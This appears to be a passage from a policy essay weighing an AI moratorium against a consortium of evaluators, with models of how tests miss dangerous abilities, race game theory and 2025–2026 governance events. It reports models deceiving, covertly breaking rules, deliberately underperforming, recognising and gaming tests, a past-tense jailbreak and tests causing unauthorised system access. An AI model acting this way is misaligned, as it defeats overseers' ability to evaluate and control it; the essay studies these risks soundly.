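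Controlling the model itself is harder. Researchers have trained models to give false information to complete a task, and the models kept doing so despite safety measures. Miotti and Wasil's objection that safeguards are missing is therefore now somewhat weaker for biological and cyber misuse, but not for systems that might escape human control, which are central to their case for a ban.

### How a test can miss a dangerous ability

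The last objection is that the tests are incomplete and unreliable. Gruetzemacher and colleagues agree that testers will probably discover some abilities only after a model has them, so they want several groups to keep searching throughout training.

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) offers a way to work out how much such a search would help. It places danger on a scale from 0 to 10. Each test targets a point on the scale, and a model cannot pass a test that requires more ability than it has. Testers estimate the danger as the highest level at which the model passes a test. Bova and colleagues assume no false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

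Suppose a regulator wants to know when a model passes level 5. The chance of missing it depends on how well the tests cover the levels between 5 and the model's true level. Bova and colleagues describe this coverage with a detection rate, r. If r is constant, the chance that every test misses the crossing is e^(−r × d), where d is the model's distance above the threshold. With a rate of 0.5, a model at level 6 has a 61 per cent chance of going undetected. A model at level 10 has only an 8 per cent chance, because the tests aimed at levels 6 to 10 could also have detected it.

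In the next example, the evaluators lack the resources to build good tests above level 6, so the rate there falls to 0.1. For a model at level 10, the exponent is now 0.5 for the first step plus 0.1 for each of the next four, or 0.9 in total. The chance of missing the crossing rises to about 40 per cent, even though the model is far beyond the threshold. If the regulator sets the threshold higher, in the range where good tests are lacking, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80 per cent.

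The formula can also show how much the consortium would benefit from using several evaluators. If a second team has the same coverage as the first and fails independently of it, the exponent doubles. The table applies this to a model at level 10 and a threshold of 5.

| Testing | Chance of missing the crossing |
|---|---|
| One team, rate 0.5 at every level | 8% |
| One team, rate 0.5 up to level 6 and 0.1 above | 41% |
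| Two independent teams with the same gap | 17% |
| Three independent teams with the same gap | 7% |
| One team, rate 2 up to level 6 and 0.1 above | 9% |

Near the threshold, three teams with mediocre tests do about as well as one team with much better tests, which supports Gruetzemacher and colleagues' case for redundancy. The gain depends on the teams missing different things. If they all use the same published test, or the model hides an ability from all of them in the same way, the extra teams add little.

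These rates are illustrative, and nobody knows the detection rate of a real test for deception or cyber-attacks. Bova and colleagues also put all dangers on one scale, although an AI system could be good at breaking into networks and poor at biology. Their model is still useful for deciding where to spend money. If evaluators test only for the most extreme dangers, they underestimate AI systems for a long time and then discover a danger with little warning. If they test only just above current abilities, they can miss a large jump. Bova and colleagues recommend balancing the two, and a central body that assigns evaluators could arrange this better than evaluators who choose their own subjects.

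Bova and colleagues also list ways a good test can fail to protect anyone. A company with a deadline may dismiss a warning as a false alarm and spend its remaining time justifying the dismissal. It may also report the risk only after adding safeguards, which hides how dangerous the model would be without them. A consortium would reduce both problems if its evaluators tested the model before and after the company added safeguards.

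### Tests in 2025 and 2026

One of the best-known measures of AI ability already has too few tests at the top of its scale. METR, formerly ARC Evals, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. This result gives a minimum for the model's ability but little information about how far the model exceeds it. METR could fix this by writing longer tasks, but it would have to do so faster than the models improve.

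Money alone may not fix the other problem. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against such behaviour before acting. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, covert actions fell from 13 per cent of cases to 0.4 per cent.

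The researchers could also read the model's written reasoning, which often showed that it recognised the situation as a test. The model took fewer covert actions when they made it more aware that it might be under evaluation, and more when they made it less aware. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests. If it did, a low rate of bad behaviour in a test would overstate how well the model behaves elsewhere. This weakens the argument for several evaluators, because a model that can recognise one laboratory's tests can probably recognise another's.

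Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that reliable testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. They also describe simpler failures. When researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as before on standard benchmarks. Other researchers got around safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

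Common standards could correct some of these faults. In a 2024 working paper, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues report that the wording of questions can change a model's score substantially, and that one well-known test gave noisy results over ten runs of the same method. Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests, but not with its safeguards removed, although removing them is cheap when a model's weights are public. A consortium could require repeated runs, enough questions for a statistically sound result, and tests of the model without its safeguards. These rules would make results easier to compare, though they would not stop a model from recognising a test.

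Testing itself can also be dangerous, and in 2026 some tests led to unauthorised access to outside systems. If the consortium certified evaluators, it would have to check how securely they worked as well as how much they found.

This evidence makes it hard to rely on a clean test result as the only condition for training a much larger model. Testing is still useful, because a test that finds a danger is strong evidence. Testers could also ask for access to a model's reasoning and to versions without safeguards, instead of only talking to the finished model, and they could keep monitoring it after release. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' plan would give evaluators a formal role during training, when they could make such demands. MAGIC would need the same tests for its own systems, but its moratorium on everyone else would not depend on those tests.

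### Developers who stay outside the system

An evaluator can test only the models it can access. The consortium would evaluate open-source projects that came forward, but it would leave the others, and any rogue states, to bodies that control compute. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that even cooperating regulators have few ways to monitor open-source projects. They note that AI systems without the usual safeguards were already circulating on the dark web by 2023.

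Relying on compute controls brings the two proposals closer together. A government that required every large developer to register with the consortium would need much of the same monitoring as a moratorium, including knowledge of where the chips are. It would not need to lower a compute limit each year or prove that training runs had stayed below it. Monitoring would show the consortium which developers had failed to register, and a government would then have to stop them. MAGIC's supporters would also have to stop anyone who ignored their ban, so the objection about open-source projects and rogue states applies to both plans.

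### The parts of a consortium that exist in 2026

Several bodies do parts of the consortium's proposed work, but none meets all three of its objectives, which were to act as an intermediary and coordinate joint responses, to set standards quickly, and to advise regulators and certify evaluators.

The closest match to a shared body of evaluators is a network of government institutes that began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In their founding statement, its members promised technical cooperation on research, testing and guidance. They have since run joint tests, including a 2025 exercise on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the network took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science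 after a meeting in San Diego, with Britain as coordinator. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The network mainly serves the standard-setting objective. In mid-2026 it completed its first best-practice guidance, for third-party evaluators. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers topics including how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable and draw out a model's best performance. Members also published separate papers on open questions. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or prepare a model for the test. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had not resolved what to share publicly and what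 to share privately.

Governments pay for the institutes, so no institute depends on fees from the companies whose models it tests. But the guidance took about two years to appear, which is slow given that the objective stressed speed, and evaluators are free to ignore it. The network does not certify evaluators, and its work so far concerns how to measure a danger, so it gives developers no agreed response to one.

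The European Union's AI Act comes closer to giving evaluations legal force, because it obliges providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them. As Paskov and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Office can ask a provider for safety measures, remove a model from the market or impose fines. The Office therefore has enforcement power that the consortium lacks. Providers carry out and pay for their own evaluations, though the Office may also run one or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office would still need to know which evaluators to trust, and a consortium could help by certifying them.

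American states have also turned to outside checks. California's SB 53 requires transparency about safety frameworks and the reporting of incidents, and in 2026 California and Illinois also adopted laws on auditors and independent verification. Certification is the consortium objective closest to these verification laws, because a state that relies on an outside check has to decide whose checks count. The effect will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the verifier. If developers do both, lenient verifiers will have the same advantage that the firm Quick had over Strict, unless the state withdraws approval from verifiers that lower their standards.

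In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay calling for slower development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let third-party evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged to match this at OpenAI, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, September 2026). Embedded evaluators would help the intermediary by giving outsiders the access they lacked in 2023, and they could see a model during training instead of shortly before its release. But a company could influence them more easily, especially if it paid them and could end the arrangement. They would be better protected if a common fund paid them and a consortium chose who went to which company.

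The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, adds an external auditor and also covers internal controls and a board committee (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). An auditor could serve as an intermediary and give regulators an independent view, but the accord has no legal force. If AI companies pay their own auditors, as companies do in ordinary financial auditing, the accord will need rules on the auditor's independence, much as the consortium proposal does.

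The main thing missing is a joint response to a dangerous result. Of these initiatives, Amodei's essay comes closest to proposing one, because it also called for the industry to coordinate the pace of development. Anthropic unilaterally committed only to the embedded evaluators.

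## Whether states would join and comply

A government that stops its own companies from training larger models has to worry, like a company that pauses alone, that its rivals may carry on. Hausenloy and colleagues gave reasons why a state might join MAGIC, and Miotti and Wasil added penalties for states that refused. These incentives are strongest for countries that do not build frontier AI and weakest for the United States, which would give up the most.

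### What joining offers each state

Members of MAGIC would get a share of its discoveries and later of its profits, a say in how AI develops, and a lower risk of catastrophe. Miotti and Wasil also promise them technical expertise. States that stayed out would face sanctions and export controls on advanced chips.

| Inducement | United States | China | A state with no AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
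| Shared discoveries | few it could not make itself | research it now has to match alone | results it could not produce |
| A say in AI's development | less control than it has now | some influence over American work | influence it lacks today |
| Lower risk | yes | yes | yes, at almost no cost |
| Chip export controls | mostly its own weapon | already partly in force | a serious threat |
| Sanctions | hard for others to impose | costly for both sides | hard to resist |

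Hausenloy and colleagues point out that developing countries cannot restrain global technology companies on their own and may suffer some of the worst damage from dangerous systems. A say in MAGIC's decisions would help them, but it would reduce the influence of the United States, whose government has more authority over those companies than any other.

Every state would want the lower risk, but could get it without joining. If the United States and China stopped training dangerous models, a country outside the treaty would be just as safe as a member. The treaty's backers would therefore need benefits they could withhold from nonmembers, such as MAGIC's discoveries and access to chips.

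The threat of withholding chips is weak against the two leading states, the United States and China. The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022, so China already faces part of the penalty for refusing to join. A promise to lift these controls would be a stronger incentive, although the moratorium would bar China from using the chips for large training runs of its own. The supply of advanced chips depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands, which could in theory cut off the United States, but both rely on American military protection.

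Penalties would hurt small countries most, though their joining would usually matter least. The exception is a country with cheap electricity, plenty of money and no objection to hosting foreign data centres, because companies could move their training there if it stayed out.

Miotti and Wasil's one-year timetable for a treaty began with either the United States or Britain capping training runs by government order. That country would then draft the treaty and present it at a second summit six months after Bletchley. Starting at home is quick because a president needs no foreign consent, and American companies were training most of the largest models. But the first country would be limiting its own developers before any rival had promised anything. It could reduce that danger by passing a cap that took effect only when China adopted the same one.

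No major AI power adopted a cap. Trump revoked even the American reporting rule for the largest runs in January 2025.

### The competition objection

The argument from competition is stronger against MAGIC than against a simple pause. In a pause, the leading state stops ahead of everyone else and can later resume from there. If it joined MAGIC, it would send its best researchers and methods to a laboratory shared with its rivals. If it then left the treaty, the other members' scientists would keep what they had learned.

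A state would also gain most from cheating when every other state complied, because its secret programme would have no competitors. If it built a superintelligent system first, it might be powerful enough to ignore sanctions, so the penalties would fall mainly on states that cheated and failed to build one. A government that follows this reasoning has grounds to suspect even a state that means to comply, and to keep a secret programme of its own as insurance. The Soviet Union set a precedent for such cheating when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and went on running a huge secret weapons programme. Western governments learned the programme's true size only from defectors.

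Many American politicians already see AI as a race. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, cite a writer at the American Enterprise Institute who warned that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. He pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's announcement of a path to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint could provoke China to race.

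An example with invented numbers shows how much a state's choice can depend on its government's estimate of the danger. Suppose that joining MAGIC is worth 40 units to a state, and that MAGIC carries a 1 per cent risk of a catastrophe that would mean a loss of 1,000 units. The expected value of joining is 40 − 10 = 30. Racing is worth 60, but the state expects penalties of 10 and a risk r of the same catastrophe, which leaves 50 − 1,000r. The two choices are equal when r is 2 per cent. A government that puts r at 1 per cent values racing at 40 and races, while one that puts it at 4 per cent values racing at 10 and joins.

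Each extra 10 units of penalty lowers this break-even point by just one percentage point, so a government that saw no danger at all would join only if it expected to lose at least 30 units.

Distrust pushes the other way. Suppose the state believes that a rival is racing in secret. It bears the risk from the rival's programme whether or not it joins, so that risk drops out of the comparison. But a share in MAGIC might be worth only 10 to a country that the rival could soon dominate. Joining is then worth nothing after the 1 per cent risk, and racing is better unless the state's own programme would add a risk of more than 5 per cent. (The real shift would be smaller, because racing is also worth less against a rival who might win.)

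Many AI researchers put the danger above both figures. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 of them, in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster such as permanent loss of human control. The survey asked about advanced AI in general, not the extra risk from one state's programme. Heads of government may also doubt the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, and a government that does so will set r close to zero.

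### Whether a race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions of people who want the United States to race to artificial superintelligence (ASI), but conclude that it should not. ASI means AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task. Advocates of racing assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons, and that governments know this and care most about survival. But then China would know it too, and would see an American project as a threat to its existence. China could steal the results, which would erase the American lead. If American security was too good for that, China could attack the data centres and chip factories before the project was finished.

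A system that gave its owner a decisive advantage, enough to defeat any army, would also be a disaster if it escaped control. It would probably have to improve very fast to get so far ahead of everyone else, which would leave little time to work out how to control it.

Katzke and Futerman support the prediction of war with a simulation exercise run by a group that included Ross Gruetzemacher, who also led the proposal for the evaluators' consortium. States that were falling behind in the exercise regularly turned to military force. Players in a game lose nothing real by starting a war, so this is weak evidence about what Beijing would do.

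They conclude that the choice is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The table gives one state's payoffs in their example.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

If p is the state's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back, then holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when p is above one in nine. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that inspections could support a treaty even if they were far from perfect.

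The answer depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If it were 12, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side follows its own interest and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The competition objection depends on this value being high. Katzke and Futerman set it low because a lone racer risks war and loss of control, but a government that expected to win without either would set it higher.

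Another of their examples shows how a treaty could help without changing anyone's view of the technology. In it, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance that its own ASI would escape control, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build ASI if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, it will build. A treaty that cut the chance of China building ASI to below 10 per cent would reverse that decision.

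Roussel and colleagues work out a fuller game between a front-runner and a laggard. If a state races and wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, at a cost C to both sides. A safe win is worth 1. Their formula for when a state should pause, provided that its rival also pauses, is

C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1.

Here W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and s is the chance of a safe outcome when racing, 0.85. B is the boost from racing, equal to (1 − s) divided by a measure of technological uncertainty, and q is the state's chance of losing if both sides behave alike. If the winner takes everything and the uncertainty is 0.1, the condition becomes C ≥ 5.2q − 1. The similar condition for pausing while the rival races is C ≥ 19.7q − 1.

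For two evenly matched states, q is 0.5. Each should then race if it considers a catastrophe less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it considers a catastrophe more than about 8.9 times as bad, it should pause even if the other races. Between these values, it should pause only if it trusts the other to pause too.

The results change when one state is ahead. If the front-runner would win 88 per cent of the time, it should pause whenever the laggard does, however small C is, and once C exceeds about 1.4 it should pause even if the laggard races. The laggard should race against a pausing leader until C reaches about 3.6. In this model the state that is behind is harder to persuade, because a leader that pauses keeps its lead and still expects to win later. This contradicts the first half of the competition objection. MAGIC would take away the leader's advantage, so the result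 favours a plain moratorium over a shared laboratory.

A smaller prize also makes restraint easier. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the lower threshold for evenly matched states falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Rendall and colleagues report two reasons to expect a smaller prize. Spies might soon copy any breakthrough, and the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from ASI. Roussel and colleagues' paper had not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

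Both game-theory papers deal with ASI, which no economy yet depends on, so a ban on it is easier than the one MAGIC needs. Katzke and Futerman rely on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell military from civilian uses and when the technology is not integrated into the rest of society. Otherwise inspectors must see so much that they learn secrets a state needs to protect. Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty on AI in general would not meet these conditions. A cap at 10^24 FLOP probably wouldn't either, because it covers models that businesses already use, and inspectors would have to examine ordinary commercial data centres.

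### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rely on threats to prevent a race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that states will sabotage any rival project that endangers their survival, starting with cyber-attacks and escalating, if necessary, to strikes on data centres. Fear of sabotage would discourage every state from trying to dominate the others.

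A later plan that builds on MAGIC combines this threat with shared computing sites, located far from cities so that in an extreme case a member could bomb them without killing many people. This might reassure a government that feared a rival would capture the laboratory. The plan also urges France, Britain and the European Union to press other states to join by announcing in advance what kind of AI development would make them intervene.

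Such threats work only if the other side believes them. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyber-attacks would be enough, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. They think war would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, but by then there might be only days to decide. AI abilities are also harder to measure than missile stockpiles, so two governments could disagree about who was ahead.

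### The Montreal Protocol and the Baruch Plan

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the 1987 Montreal Protocol as evidence that the world can give up a dangerous technology. Under it, countries phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually ratified it. National rules came first there as well. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, nine years before the treaty, whereas Miotti and Wasil hoped for a gap of one year.

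The Montreal Protocol had three advantages that MAGIC would lack, at least initially. First, chemical companies could sell substitutes, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Nobody has a substitute for large AI models that is both as capable and provably safe. Second, a multilateral fund paid developing countries to convert their factories, and they had ten extra years to do it, while MAGIC's largest payments would come only after its research had succeeded. Third, members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty. Miotti and Wasil's export controls are the closest equivalent, but they would hurt China much more than the United States.

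Compliance with the Montreal Protocol was also easier to check than compliance with an AI agreement would be, because banned gases can be measured in the air and a hidden training run would leave no such trace. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Monitoring stations had detected the increase without anyone entering a factory. Other scientists later traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

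The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer precedent, because it proposed an international monopoly. Bernard Baruch presented it to the United Nations for the American government when no other country had the atomic bomb. Under the plan, an International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Permanent members of the Security Council would not be able to veto punishment for violations.

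The Soviet Union objected that the Baruch Plan would require it to open its territory while the Americans kept their bombs. It wanted to ban and destroy the weapons first and arrange controls afterwards. It also treated intrusive inspection as interference in its internal affairs, and refused to give up the veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet participation. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

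Miotti and Wasil answer the first objection better than Baruch did, because under their plan the leading state would limit itself before asking others to. Inspection would cause the same quarrel as in 1946. Baruch insisted on removing the veto and lost Soviet support. Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty keeps the veto, since suspected violations would be reported to the Security Council. This might attract both the United States and China, but each could block any action against itself.

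Unlike an atomic bomb, an AI system beyond anyone's control would also threaten the country that built it. This helps MAGIC, because a rival that believes in the danger has a reason for restraint that Stalin did not have in 1946.

### What governments did after Bletchley

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. They acknowledged that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to cooperate on research and policy, but they created no body with power over developers. The summit fell short of even an adequate outcome by Miotti and Wasil's criteria, which required governments to acknowledge the risk of extinction and agree in principle to limit scaling.

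The second summit took place in Seoul about six months later. Miotti and Wasil had hoped that governments would be considering a treaty by then, but the summit instead produced safety promises from companies and the beginnings of the network of government testing institutes. At the Paris summit of February 2025, China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The hosts had renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called the next one, in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit. The new names reflected a growing interest in economic use. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies.

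China was more willing to talk about institutions, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. The proposal makes it plausible that China would join some international body, but it also suggests that China would rather host one than accept the authority of one designed in the West.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which in their model would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence includes the American executive order of 2023, the Bletchley Declaration and the new safety institutes. They leave out the order's revocation and the American stance in Paris, which suggest the opposite. Events in late 2026 support their argument somewhat better.

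After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, the White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The dialogue is about AI in general, which the Trump administration now calls superintelligence or SI. The two sides also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, according to Stan (2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

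In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, and to use the channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported his remarks in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his account and that of the Chinese state agency Xinhua, which said Xi wanted to work together to keep AI under human control. Neither government put the military agreement in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China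 leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent also said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. On the same trip Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which rules out MAGIC as long as he holds to it.

The two governments' agreement is closer to the evaluators' consortium than to MAGIC. They would compare testing methods and warn each other of danger, both of which Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted their consortium to do, and neither side would have to stop training anything. Such steps require little of either government, so they are poor evidence that either would accept a cap. The incident channel could still be useful for a later treaty, because if one side reports its accidents honestly for several years, the other will have better grounds for trusting its promises.

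### Public opinion and calls from the industry

The polls that Miotti and Wasil cited in 2023 came from two campaigning organisations. The AI Policy Institute, which wants stricter AI policy, surveyed Americans and found that 82 per cent preferred to slow AI development, 8 per cent wanted to speed it up, and 83 per cent thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. Control AI, Miotti's own organisation, commissioned the YouGov poll in which British voters supported a global watchdog and 74 per cent wanted the government to prevent AI from reaching superhuman abilities.

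The majorities are large enough that bias in the questions probably does not explain all of them. A Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, which Roussel and colleagues also cite, found that 61 per cent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity. A later Future of Life Institute survey found that 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But none of these results shows whether people would still support a limit if China refused one, which is the question an American president would face.

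By 2026 some of the people building frontier AI were asking for restraint. Dario Amodei's September essay called for global cooperation as well as coordination within the industry, and Sam Altman agreed that development needed pacing. Their companies would benefit from a common limit, since each could then slow down without losing customers to the other. Neither man can make promises for Chinese laboratories. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had by contrast written in August of the need to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals".

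On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and was by then Zuckerberg's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humans could hardly control a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. He urged AI researchers to leave the "default path", but he proposes no limit or treaty in the passages that VOA quotes. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. With such a law, the United States would take the first step that Miotti and Wasil asked for in 2023, but Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest he would veto it.

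## Whether one laboratory would hold too much power

Even a government that believed in the danger and trusted its rivals to comply might refuse to create MAGIC because of the power it would hold. MAGIC would own the only systems above the moratorium threshold, and its proposers expect its later systems to do a large share of paid work. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that AI abilities grow so fast after AGI is built that the first project to build it becomes, in effect, a world government.

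The objection combines four dangers. A state or faction might take control of the laboratory, or people inside it might misuse its systems. It might make a serious mistake with no competitor to spot it. It might be slower than many separate groups at learning how to make AI safe. MAGIC's proposers have a decent answer to some of these dangers and almost none to others.

### Capture by a state or faction

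Hausenloy and colleagues rely mainly on broad membership, and to a lesser extent on a neutral site and an international staff. These safeguards would make it awkward for one government to run MAGIC openly, but a state that supplied most of the chips, electricity or researchers could get its way by threatening to withdraw them. Nationality is the last of the four hiring criteria, and American companies led the field in 2023, so Americans would probably fill many of the posts.

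Because MAGIC would admit few people to its most advanced research, few governments would have anyone in a position to see a takeover happening.

The larger gap is that the proposal has no voting rule for the members, no court to hear disputes and no way to remove the laboratory's leaders, although it details biometric locks and where scientists may work after they leave. A short paper that offers one possible scenario could hardly contain a full constitution. Still, broad membership prevents a takeover only if the members can outvote whoever is attempting it, so it isn't an adequate safeguard as the proposal stands.

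### Misuse by insiders

MAGIC's protection is stronger here. Hausenloy and colleagues point to nuclear facilities, which monitor scientists' finances, psychological fitness and personal connections to catch threats early. MAGIC would do something similar, and each research group would see only its own part of the work. These precautions should stop most individual thieves, though spies got past comparable ones during the Manhattan Project.

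MAGIC's checks would not stop the people in charge, who would run them and could see every part of the project. A scientist who noticed the director misusing a system would face prison for telling an outsider, and the proposal provides no protected channel for reporting it. Whistleblowing is among the most practical ways to catch a government that breaks an AI treaty, and MAGIC's secrecy rules would discourage it inside the laboratory that mattered most.

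A later plan by William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, is meant to limit the leaders as well. The project would encrypt each model's weights and divide them among its nine founding countries, and nobody could use a stored model unless six of the nine agreed. The plan suggests doing this with a technique called secret sharing. In the simplest case, which needs two holders, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder receives one point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a single point is compatible with every possible key. To require six holders, the line is replaced with a curve that takes six points to determine.

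This would work well for a model in storage. A running model is harder to protect because the computers need the decrypted weights and somebody has to operate those computers. MacAskill proposes the scheme only if it is technically feasible. He also wants any rules about the system's values to require two-thirds of the votes, which should prevent the system from being loyal to a single country or person. That requirement would have little effect unless testers could detect hidden loyalties.

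### Errors that no rival would notice

When a company releases a faulty model, its competitors and customers will point out the fault, but MAGIC would have no competitors and, at first, no customers. Hausenloy and colleagues answer that MAGIC would work slowly and prove each system safe, which a monopoly can do more easily.

Working slowly does not help much if the safety proof is wrong. To find the flaw, somebody outside the team would have to repeat the work with full access to the system, which a body like the evaluators' consortium could do. The MAGIC proposal makes outside auditing optional, but a laboratory without rivals needs it more than a company does.

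### Slower research on safety

MAGIC's proposers concede that one laboratory could hold too much power, and their answer depends on how well the moratorium works. If nobody else could build more dangerous systems, a delay at MAGIC would only postpone the benefits. But models below the compute limit would keep improving, so MAGIC would have limited time to find a safe design before outsiders caught up.

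They cite two articles by Yoshua Bengio for their fallback of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories. Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and co-winner of the 2018 Turing Award, also set out a full design of his own that autumn.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) expects regulation to fail somewhere, because some government will have weak rules or a criminal group will ignore the rules. Sooner or later, an AI system may then pursue harmful goals outside anyone's control. He wants laboratories in several democracies to prepare by developing defensive AI systems more capable than such a "rogue" AI.

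The laboratories would be independent non-profit organisations funded mostly by governments. A multilateral organisation would coordinate them, set safety standards and perhaps pool computing power. It would also work with a global body that included non-democratic countries. The laboratories could not use their systems to seek military or economic dominance. They would share their defensive methods with one another but keep them secret from the public, and would pass on safe applications, for example in medicine, to academics and companies.

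Bengio gives two reasons for having several laboratories. If one of the democracies collapsed into dictatorship, the others would have AI of similar strength. And if one laboratory lost control of a system, that system would face several others at least as capable, so one failure would not be decisive. He also thinks a little competition among groups that share results speeds up research, and notes that only a few laboratories made the early advances in deep learning. That example supports a small network more than a field of hundreds of companies.

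More laboratories also mean more chances of an accident. If each laboratory had a 2 per cent chance of losing control of a dangerous system (an invented figure), the chance of at least one such accident among five independent laboratories would be 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6 per cent. The network would be safer than a single laboratory only if the other four could contain the system in more than about 79 per cent of cases, since 9.6 × 0.21 is about 2. Nobody has evidence for a containment rate that high. Independence is also doubtful, because laboratories that share methods will share some mistakes. Shared mistakes would reduce the number of separate accidents but also make the other laboratories' systems less reliable as a defence.

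The network might also start the kind of race it is supposed to prevent. Bengio compares its secrecy to that of military research, but says the enemy would be rogue AI, not another country. Beijing might not believe this if a group of democracies were secretly building the most capable AI in the world. Bengio also admits that nobody yet knows how to build a system guaranteed to be safe. MAGIC could stop and wait, but his laboratories would have to stay ahead of any rogue AI.

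The network would still need good rules at the top. A faction that controlled the umbrella organisation's standards and pooled computers could put pressure on every laboratory. Bengio wants the laboratories to be independent because he sees this risk, but he leaves the voting rules open, as the MAGIC proposal does. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) still lists the concentration of power among strong actors as one of three catastrophic risks, along with chaos caused by weak actors and the loss of control to rogue AIs.

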